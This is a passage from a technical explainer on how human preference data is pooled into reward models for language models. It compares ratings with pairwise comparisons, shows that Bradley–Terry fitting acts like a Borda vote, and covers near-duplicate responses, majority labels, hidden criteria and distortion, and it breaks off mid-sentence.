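Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people both rate and compare the same items. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings per genre on five criteria. They first rated every painting in their genre from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed.

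The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had seen reference paintings for each level. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely in their comparisons than in their ratings.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
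| Correlation between one expert's ranking and the consensus | 0.777–0.923 | 0.714–0.870 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

For the third row, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into the comparisons they implied.

Differences in how strictly experts scored don't explain most of these gains. All three measures of agreement depend only on how each expert ordered the paintings, so they wouldn't change if one expert were two points stricter than the others. Ratings probably did worse for three other reasons. With 50 paintings and five possible scores, each expert had to give many paintings the same score. Each expert also rated a painting only once per criterion but saw it in about 24 comparisons, which gave random errors more chance to cancel out. Finally, the experts already knew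 the paintings when the comparisons began. Differences in strictness would be a further problem for anyone who averaged the raw ratings.

Comparisons also took about fifteen times as long as ratings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. At the average pace, the one expert would have needed about seven hours, and the three experts about an hour and a half in total. Three experts out of five will naturally resemble the whole panel more than one does, so the correlations aren't directly comparable, but a developer with a fixed budget might do better by having more people give ratings.

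An earlier experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), reported in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared two ways of measuring how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, using the same number of judgements for each method. Some workers rated each term from −4 to 4. Others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, a method called best-worst scaling. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

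To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the judgements at random into two halves and compared the rankings the halves produced. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgements. The difference was much larger for difficult items such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong", for example), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Ratings were less reliable partly because individual workers were inconsistent. When they rated the same term twice, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first.

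The comparison still favours best-worst scaling somewhat, because one judgement covers four terms and settles five of the six possible pairs. Two halves of a dataset can also agree because both contain the same bias, so a reliable ranking may still be wrong.

People whose preferences differ still disagree when they make pairwise comparisons. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of language models' emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters made the same choice in 57.6% of comparisons on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 between pairs of raters.

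### Information that rankings discard

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, and they know of only one work that argues the opposite. In that work, Wang and Shah prove that ratings can carry more information than rankings even if nothing is known about how people use the scale.

Their basic case has two items and two reviewers, each randomly assigned a different item to score. Each item has a true value, and each reviewer reports a strictly increasing function of it, which an adversary may choose. Since neither reviewer sees both items, there are no rankings to use, and a method that relies on rankings can only guess which item is better and will be right half the time.

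Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better. If one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, the higher score only identifies the generous reviewer. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for all possible scales. But a partly random rule does:

chance of choosing the item with the higher score = ½ × (1 + w(gap))

Here w can be any strictly increasing function with values in [0, 1). One option is gap ÷ (1 + gap), with which the rule chooses almost at random when the scores are close and almost always chooses the higher score when they are far apart.

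*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two items whose true values are 4 and 7. Reviewer 1 would score them 1 and 5, and Reviewer 2 would score them 6 and 8. With the function above, the rule performs as follows:

| Who scores the better item | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 8 | 1 | 93.75% |
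| Reviewer 1 | 5 | 6 | 25% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 59.4% of the time.

This always works because the two gaps in the table, each the better item's score minus the worse item's, add up to a positive number whatever scales the reviewers use. Here the sum is (8 − 1) + (5 − 6) = 6. Grouping the same numbers by reviewer gives (5 − 1) + (8 − 6), where both brackets are positive because each reviewer would give the better item a higher score. So if one gap is negative, the other must be positive and larger in size. The rule gives larger gaps more weight, so it gains more from the positive gap than it loses from the negative one.

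The proof does not guarantee a useful advantage over guessing. If Reviewer 1 reported the true values and Reviewer 2 added 100 to them, the same rule would be right only 50.01% of the time. In a simulation with well-calibrated reviewers, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, whereas choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a point to true values between 0 and 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and choosing the higher score was no better than guessing.

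Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two items. Their method starts with a ranking that respects every reviewer's order. It then finds neighbouring items that the reviewers' orders leave undecided and applies the random rule to scores from two different reviewers. If every true ranking is equally likely, this recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' orders, because the scores give some evidence about the undecided pairs.

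This result gives little support for using Ana's eight points. She, Ben and Chloe each judged both responses, so we already know how each of them ranks the two. The proof also assumes a true order that every reviewer would report after seeing both items. Ana and Ben ranked the responses in opposite orders, so their ratings cannot both be increasing functions of the same true value. Wang and Shah exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings. Their result is more relevant to developers who believe raters share a standard and want to compare responses judged by different people.

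### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

Ratings can also show whether a response is any good. A response may win every comparison because the alternatives are terrible, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero point, so they can't be used to detect this. Zhao and colleagues therefore ordered the paintings by comparison, then placed that order on the scale from 1 to 5 using a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two ways of computing the scores then gave nearly identical results, differing by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the reference paintings.

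Fageot and colleagues combine comparisons and ratings in one statistical model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold between a favourable and an unfavourable rating. The model learns this threshold and the real items' scores from the data.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula applies to both approve-or-disapprove ratings and direct comparisons. If two excellent responses lie 3 and 4 points above the approval threshold, raters approve of them 95% and 98% of the time, so it would take many ratings to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough. Comparisons are therefore useful for ordering excellent responses, which ratings already separate well from poor ones.

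Fageot and colleagues tested the model on simulated data. When they chose pairs at random, had a comparison and a rating use the same amount of the budget, and counted all items equally, mixing the two had no advantage, and comparisons alone did slightly better. They then had a comparison use eight times as much of the budget as a rating, gave the best items much more weight in the measure of accuracy, and used the early ratings to select promising items for comparison. At the largest budget in one such test, accuracy was about 0.6 with either kind of judgement alone and over 0.9 with a mixture, where 1 is perfect. Almost any mixture worked if each kind received at least 10% of the budget.

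These conditions plausibly hold when training language models, since the policy moves towards the highest-scoring responses. But the simulations involved no human raters, and SCoRa uses a single threshold for all ratings. Ana and Ben might start to approve of responses at very different ratings, and with a shared threshold, the different ways they use the scale would affect the scores again.

### Who has more influence in a pool of comparisons

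A pooled reward model counts every comparison equally, so people who make more comparisons have more influence. Suppose the raters judge many questions like the one about the microwave, and Ana always prefers the detailed answer while Ben and Chloe always prefer the cautious one. If Ana makes 300 comparisons and the other two make 100 each, the detailed answer wins 300 out of 500, or 60%. The fitted reward model scores it 0.41 points higher, although two of the three raters prefer the cautious one.

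Developers could divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made, which would reduce the detailed answer's share to one third. But they would need to know who made each comparison, and a rater who made one hasty choice would have as much influence as a rater who made 300 careful ones.

Consistent raters also have more influence, even when everybody makes the same number of comparisons. If Ana always picks A and Ben picks B 60% of the time, A wins 70% of their pooled comparisons. Counting people would give a tie, but Ana is 50 percentage points away from an even split and Ben is only 10. If Chloe also picked B 60% of the time, A would still win 60% of all comparisons, even though two of the three raters favour B.

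The Bradley–Terry model shows how this resembles the problem with ratings. If a rater's choices follow the model, then

chance of picking A = logistic(consistency × (private score of A − private score of B))

Careful raters choose more consistently than distracted ones. Multiplying a rater's private scores by ten changes their choices in the same way as making them ten times more consistent. So although a comparison removes the multiplier from a single choice, it can reappear in how often the rater picks each option over many choices. Its effect is limited because nobody can pick A more than 100% of the time, whereas a rater's influence on a sum of ratings grows with every extra point.

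We can't tell from the choices alone whether an inconsistent rater has weak preferences, finds the responses hard to judge or isn't paying attention. Giving inconsistent raters less influence may be desirable when they are inattentive, but it could also reduce the influence of people who read slowly or work in a second language.

Even experts vary in consistency. When Zhao and colleagues repeated some pairs, their experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each expert was equally reliable on every pair, the least consistent expert picked their usual favourite about 88% of the time and the most consistent about 97%. The most consistent expert would then have nearly a quarter more influence than the least consistent.

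### Which pairs, and in what state of mind

A reward model also has to estimate the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose 70% of one group of raters prefer A to B, 70% of a second group prefer B to A, and 70% of each group prefer B to C. If the first group compares A with B and the second compares B with C, the fitted scores rank A first, and the model predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time. If the groups swap pairs, B ranks first, even though the raters and the responses are the same.

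Assigning pairs to raters at random would prevent this error. Developers still have to choose which pairs to collect, and the best choice depends on the purpose. In the simulations by Fageot and colleagues, concentrating on pairs of promising items helped, but such data would provide little information about how bad the worst responses are.

The same person may also choose differently when tired or upset. Pairwise comparison removes the effect of a bad mood that lowers both responses' scores equally, but it doesn't correct for a change in what the rater values. Suppose raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 70% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when exhausted. If they make half their comparisons in each state, the careful answer wins 55% of the time. If they make 80% while exhausted, it wins only 46%, and the reward model will favour the soothing answer.

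Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that such shifts can survive the pooling of many judgements. Independent variations around a stable preference would average out, but long working hours or distressing material could push many raters in the same direction. They present this as an untested hypothesis and include a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot responses.

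An overall comparison also hides how the rater weighs the criteria. Ben picks B if helpfulness and safety count equally for him, but he would pick A if helpfulness counted more than twice as much as safety. Zhao and colleagues asked for separate judgements on each criterion partly for this reason. Two experts who agree about both technique and mood may still reach different overall verdicts if one cares most about technique and the other about mood.

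The form of the question can change the weights. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, asked 80 business students to evaluate ski trips on behalf of a company. A chart showed how much the company valued each feature, such as price or snow, so the researchers knew the right weights. For every feature, going from the worst level to the middle one was worth exactly as much as going from the middle to the best. The students still gave the first step too much weight, by 18% when they rated single trips and by 39% when they chose the best of three. In a second experiment, with 60 students and more complicated values, the figures were 21% and 30%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

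Huber and colleagues suggest that people simplify a choice by eliminating options that do very badly on any one feature. If raters compare chatbot responses this way, a response with one conspicuous weakness would lose more often than the raters' own values justify. People in the experiments chose among three options described by five short facts, so the effect might be smaller for two long texts, where weaknesses are harder to spot.

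## Which voting rule does a pooled reward model apply?

Fitting a pooled reward model turns contradictory comparisons into a single ranking, so it works as a voting rule. If data are unlimited and every response has its own adjustable score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, as in the election method Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers apply this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

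### Five raters and three responses

Suppose a user asks how to lose five kilos in a month. Response A is a crash diet with daily menus, Response B is a moderate plan of diet and exercise, and Response C is a few lines of encouragement with no plan. Three of five raters rank them A, B, C. The other two consider the crash diet dangerous and rank them B, C, A.

A beats each of its rivals by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to every other response in one-to-one comparisons. Borda's method gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. Dividing by 10, the maximum possible, gives Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

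We can get the same numbers from the comparisons. B wins 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its average is 70%. A wins 60% against both B and C, so its average is 60%. This average is the Borda score, the probability that a rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

If every rater compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55, with C fixed at 0.

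| Pair | Raters who chose the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B above A, although the majority prefers A. No three scores could match all three votes, because B's unanimous win over C requires a large gap between their scores, while A's narrow win over C requires a small one. The scores with the smallest loss put B first.

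If the developers leave C out of the data, only the vote between A and B remains, and A scores 0.41 points above B. Everybody considers C worse than B, yet including it changes which of the other two wins. Further training then magnifies the difference. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the optimal policy makes B 4.6 times as likely as A with C in the data, and A 7.6 times as likely as B without it.

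### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda scores

To prove the result, Halpern and colleagues assume that we know the true share of raters who prefer each response in every pair, that each response has its own score, and that developers draw both responses in each pair from the same pool.

The first step finds the point where the loss stops falling. Take one pair, A and some rival. If we raise A's score slightly, the average loss on that pair changes at this rate:

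predicted share choosing A − actual share choosing A

When the prediction is too low, the rate is negative, so raising A's score reduces the loss. When the prediction is too high, lowering A's score does. At the best fit neither change helps, which means that the errors must cancel out across all of A's rivals:

average predicted share for A = average actual share for A = Borda score of A

In the example, the prediction for A is 18 percentage points too low against B and 18 points too high against C. The two predictions average 60%, which is A's Borda score.

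The second step shows that a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted score. So far A's rivals are B and C, while B's are A and C. To give all three responses the same list of rivals, we can count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both the predicted and the actual total and leaves the order of the Borda scores unchanged. The average prediction for a response with score t is then

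f(t) = average over all responses Z of logistic(t − score of Z)

Every term increases with t, so f does too. Since each response's Borda score equals f of its fitted score, the two scores rank the responses in the same order.

This second step fails if different responses are compared with different alternatives, which is why the fitted order changed in the earlier example when two groups of raters swapped pairs. Even when all responses are compared with the same alternatives, the result depends on how often each alternative appears. In the diet example, A would come first if C made up less than a fifth of the responses that developers sampled.

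The first step works only if a best fit exists, and there may be none if one response wins every comparison, because its score can then grow without limit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore add a penalty for large scores and prove that the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

They also ran a small simulation in which the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.8 was worth its own value, and a number above 0.8 was worth either double its value or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a factor the model could not observe. The largest numbers were worth the most on average, but they lost to almost every other response half the time. Their Borda scores were therefore only about 0.5, the same as for responses worth about 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average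 values.

The mathematics is much older than language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation from the first step in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Lester Ford rediscovered it in 1957, and two others restated it in later decades. All of them assumed that the choices came from a Bradley–Terry model. In that case the voting rule hardly matters, because the true scores, the majority verdicts and the Borda scores all give the same order. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for language models in 2023. The result matters more for language models because raters who disagree about values won't fit a single Bradley–Terry model.

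### Which responses the rule puts first

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score can also be calculated one rater at a time. A response's score is the share of the other responses that a rater places below it, averaged over all raters. For A, this share is 100% for three raters and 0% for two, which averages 60%. For B, it is 50% for three raters and 100% for two, which averages 70%.

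The pooled fit is in effect another normalisation. It replaces each rater's private scores with ranks and treats every step in rank as equally large. The two raters who reject the crash diet place C between B and A, so each of their preferences for B counts as two steps. The other three place nothing between A and B, so each of their preferences for A counts as one step. B therefore gains four steps and loses three. We can't tell from the data whether the two raters feel twice as strongly. Their preferences count double only because the sample happened to include a response that they rank between B and A.

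This rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide people. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the first choice of three raters and the last choice of two. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic criticism that the rule gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. For medical advice, a developer may welcome a rule that lowers the ranking of an answer two fifths of people consider dangerous. For jokes or poems, the rule could favour one that everyone finds passable over one that most people love.

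Pooling everyone's feedback anonymously can work for or against a minority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) lists the down-weighting of minority groups among the known problems of this kind of pooling. With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so a minority that disagrees always loses. But in the diet example the minority gets its way, because it ranks a third response above the majority's favourite. If the two minority raters had really ranked A second, they could still have made B win by claiming to rank A last.

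The Borda rule can reject a response that wins by both majority vote and average value, so it is not a reliable compromise between counting heads and measuring how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and 40% value it at 0. All raters value B at 3, except for a quarter of those who dislike A, who value B at 1. Everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6.0 against 2.8 for B and 2.0 for C, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B wins under the Borda rule, with a score of 0.65 against 0.60 for A and 0.25 for C.

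### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score is an average over rivals, so it changes when the same answer appears several times in slightly different words. Suppose the sample for the diet question contains four wordings of Response B, and raters split evenly between any two of them. A still wins 60% of the votes against every rival. Each wording of B wins 40% against A, 50% against each of the other three wordings and 100% against C, which averages 58%. A now comes first, although the raters' preferences are unchanged. The fitted scores become 2.50 for A, 2.43 for each wording of B and 0 for C, so A's lead over C has doubled. Extra copies of C would instead have increased B's lead over A.

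Duplicates like these are hard to avoid when developers sample the responses from a model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions of an answer depends on the sampling and filtering as much as on what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this into a formal requirement. When developers add a response that is almost identical to an existing one, the two should receive almost the same score, and the scores of all other responses should hardly change. The standard fit does not meet this requirement, so the paper proposes a weighted loss that does. It treats all possible responses as points in a space. A response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample, and the loss for each pair is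 multiplied by the weights of both responses.

In the example, suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the space. If B appears in four wordings, they split B's third and each get a weight of one twelfth. Together they count as much as B did alone, so the fitted scores return to 1.24 for A and 1.55 for every wording of B. In an experiment that used neural networks instead of freely adjustable scores, Procaccia and colleagues also found that near-duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

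The remedy requires developers to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. B wins if C occupies more than a fifth of the space, and A wins if C occupies less, so two developers with the same raters, responses and comparisons could get opposite results by measuring distance differently. The proof also assumes that preferences change gradually with distance. A measure that treated "take 200 mg" and "take 2,000 mg" as near-copies because their wording is similar would violate that assumption, since raters may strongly prefer one dose to the other.

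### Taking the majority label first

Many developers collect several judgements for each pair of responses, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that this practice is common in prominent systems and that it replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many other responses each one beats by majority vote.

The Borda theorem explains why. Once the developers have replaced the votes with majority labels, the share choosing A over B is no longer 60% but 100%. The average share that a response wins is now the fraction of its rivals that it beats. A beats two out of two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. (The developers again need a penalty on large scores, since A wins every remaining comparison.)

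The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but the size of each majority does not affect the result. A's three-to-two win over B counts as much as B's five-to-nothing win over C. Near-duplicates can still change the result when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that each response beats one rival. If the developers add a near-copy of C and raters split evenly between the two versions, B beats both of them and finishes first.

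In practice, developers can end up somewhere between the two rules. Suppose the five raters represent a large population with the same split of opinion, and the developers ask a new random panel about each pair and keep the majority label. With panels of three, A beats B in 64.8% of panels. A's average share is then 0.648 and B's is 0.676, so B still wins. With panels of five, A beats B in 68.3% of panels, the averages become 0.683 for A and 0.659 for B, and A wins. In this example, the number of raters per pair, which developers might choose based on budget and data quality, determines which response the model learns to score highest.

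Some developers drop disputed pairs. HelpSteer2, for example, excludes pairs with high disagreement. Dropping every three-to-two vote in the diet example would leave only the comparison between B and C, so the model would be fitted without any information about A.

Developers could also choose the rule openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating the share of raters who prefer each response in every pair, and deciding separately how to turn those shares into a ranking. The shares are enough to calculate the Borda ranking, the Copeland ranking, and the solution that Nash learning from human feedback looks for without fitting scores. But some familiar rules need more information. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. But B has a first place only in the first case,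 so a rule that counts first places can't work from pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda rule can work from pairwise shares.

### When the model contradicts every rater

All this assumes that each response has its own score. In that case, if every rater ranks Y above Z, the fit also ranks Y above Z. This is because Y beats any third response at least as often as Z does, and it also beats Z, so it has the higher Borda score.

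A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every response from its text, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can therefore rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater. They study linear reward models, which represent each response as a list of numbers called features and score it with a weighted sum of those features, where training changes only the weights.

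The proof uses six responses with two features. The table gives a version with concrete numbers, where the features are detail and warmth. Three raters value each point of detail at 1 and each point of warmth at 3. Two raters value each point of detail at −1 and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to each of three raters | Value to each of two raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
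| 1 | 42 | 20 | 102 | −42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 100 | −40 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 82 | −22 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 80 | −20 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.00 |

All five raters prefer Response 5 to Response 6, but the fitted model scores Response 6 higher and predicts that 49.6% of raters would choose Response 5.

Response 5 has two points less detail than Response 6 and one point more warmth, so the model would rank it higher only if the weight on warmth were more than twice the weight on detail. The three raters and the two raters all use weights that meet this condition, but the fitted weights are 0.0111 for detail and 0.0046 for warmth. On the other 14 pairs the raters split three to two, and the majority always preferred the more detailed response, which raises the fitted weight on detail. The unanimous vote for Response 5 has the opposite effect,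 but Responses 5 and 6 have such similar features that even a large change in the weights would barely alter the gap between their scores. The same change would make the predictions for many other pairs much worse, so the fit with the smallest total loss ranks Response 6 above Response 5, against the unanimous vote.

The three raters in the majority also agree on a complete ranking, from Response 1 down to Response 6. A linear model could produce this ranking, but the fitted one doesn't. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses. Training on majority labels fixes the second failure but not the first. Ge and colleagues show that no linear method can respect every unanimous preference if it uses only the majority preference on each pair, because that preference is the same whether the vote was unanimous or narrow.

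Their solution builds the ranking from the top down. At each position, it places the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model can rank there while keeping every pair in the agreed order when preferences are unanimous. They describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the new method trains better models than current methods do.

The linear model is a simplification, because many developers train the features along with the weights. But according to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that richer kinds of reward model can fail in the same way. These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained reward models. Unanimous votes are rare on contested prompts, but the problem can also occur with split votes. A four-to-one vote for Response 5 would have pulled the weights in its favour even less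 than the five-to-nothing vote did.

### Criteria that nobody recorded

The Borda theorem does not require the conflicting judgements to come from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which criterion they applied, or what day of the week it was. Fitting the reward model pools all of these in the same way.

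Suppose one person makes all the comparisons for the diet question. For 60% of them she judges helpfulness and ranks the responses A, B, C. For the other 40% she judges safety and ranks them B, C, A. If the developers don't record which criterion she used, the data look exactly like those from the five raters, and the fitted scores are again 1.24, 1.55 and 0.

The share of comparisons made on each criterion acts as its weight, but the effect of that weight also depends on which responses are sampled. A would win against B alone if more than half the comparisons were about helpfulness, but adding C raises that threshold to two thirds. With all three responses, a developer who collected 60% of the comparisons for helpfulness, intending to give it priority, would get the response that ranks highest on safety.

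Some hidden influences don't harm the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition that rules out unusual distributions, the fit orders responses by their average value if the hidden context adds an independent random error to each response's value and these errors all follow the same distribution. Developers who only need a ranking can safely ignore disagreement of this kind. These assumptions fail when a hidden factor affects some responses much more than others. In the diet example, switching from helpfulness to safety moves A from first place to last but moves B by only one place.

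### An experiment with mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to test the effects of leaving the criterion unrecorded. They noticed that reward models trained on both sets could predict the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most in the helpfulness set were ordinary requests. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 63% of the time when it judged by the original criterion.

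They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. They also measured how often each reward model picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests.

| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
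|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels rarely scored the unsafe response higher, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Training on both kinds of label restored most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the model then scored the unsafe response higher in a quarter of the pairs.

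The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In this version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training increases the chance that a score drawn at random for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. If labels for similar responses conflict, the model can fit them better by spreading probability across a wider range of scores.

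This spread can reveal that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's own range. The proportion was 0.63 for helpfulness labels and 0.53 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.41 for the mixture. The drop indicated a hidden factor even though the model had no record of which criterion each label was based on.

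Ranking responses by the average of their range gave the unsafe response the higher score more often than the standard model did. The improvement in safety came from risk-averse ranking, which uses the first percentile of each response's range, a score that the response has only a 1% chance of falling below. An unsafe but informative response does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its range is wide and its low end is poor. In a second version, which described each range by a bell curve, risk-averse ranking gave the unsafe response the higher score 20.3% of the time, down from 30.5%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

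The experiment was small, and the difference between 25.1% and 13.4% amounts to 22 pairs. Half the labels came from an AI model that often disagreed with the human raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues only scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so we don't know how much safer such a chatbot would be. The method also responds to conflict between labels whatever its cause. If some raters value a religious answer to a grieving user and others dislike it, that answer will also have a wide range, and the risk-averse ranking will mark it down just as it would an unsafe one.

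## How much is lost when strength of preference is not recorded?

Pairwise comparisons can favour a response that leaves people worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company trains it on customers' choices between responses. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

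Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80% of users 1 unit of utility each and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average gain is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

If all users pick the response that is better for them, the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. The split would be the same if the low-income students gained only 3 units, but mentioning the grant would then lower average utility by 0.2 units. So we can't tell from the comparisons which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method of turning such choices into scores always ranks responses by average utility, even with unlimited data.

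### What noisy choices reveal

People sometimes pick the response they like less, more often when they care little about the difference, so their mistakes carry some information about strength of preference. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the well-off users in the example choose the response with the grant 27% of the time, and the low-income users choose it almost always. That response then wins 41.5% of all comparisons, instead of the 20% it would win if nobody made mistakes.

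This is still the wrong verdict, and it adds little information. If the low-income students gained 3 units instead of 10, the response would win 40.6% of the time, less than one percentage point lower, even though the average would change from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 0.2.

Populations with very different strengths of preference can choose A the same percentage of the time, because the logistic curve flattens. A person who prefers A by 5 units chooses it 99.3% of the time, and one who prefers it by 10 units chooses it 99.995% of the time. Once people nearly always choose the same response, a stronger preference can hardly change their choices.

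| Population | Comparisons won by A | Average gain from A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.4 | 59.9% | +0.4 |
| 60% prefer A by 5, 40% prefer B by 5 | 59.9% | +1.0 |
| 60% prefer A by 6, 40% prefer B by 10 | 59.9% | −0.4 |

A pooled reward model would give A the same lead over B in all three cases. In the first, nobody would mind much if the chatbot gave B instead. In the second, two fifths of people strongly object to A, and in the third their objections outweigh the majority's gains.

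The problem is not limited to the logistic curve. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average utility under any continuous model of how people choose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point to an older result that if each person voted for a response with a probability equal to its utility for them, the number of votes would be an unbiased estimate of total utility. This works because the probability rises linearly with utility.

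The logistic curve is almost straight near its middle, so less consistent choices can give a better answer. If everyone in the college example were ten times less consistent, the response with the grant would correctly win, with 52.6% of comparisons. Developers would need far more comparisons to detect such a narrow majority.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion, a term from social choice theory. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons. For one population, the loss is the ratio

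best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method delivers

The distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means it can deliver as little as half the best achievable average.

The results depend on how consistently users choose. Gölz and colleagues write this as β, the number by which the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies a difference in utility. This is not the β that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because utilities run from 0 to 1, β determines how often a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one. A user who does so 99% of the time has a β of about 4.6.

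When each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

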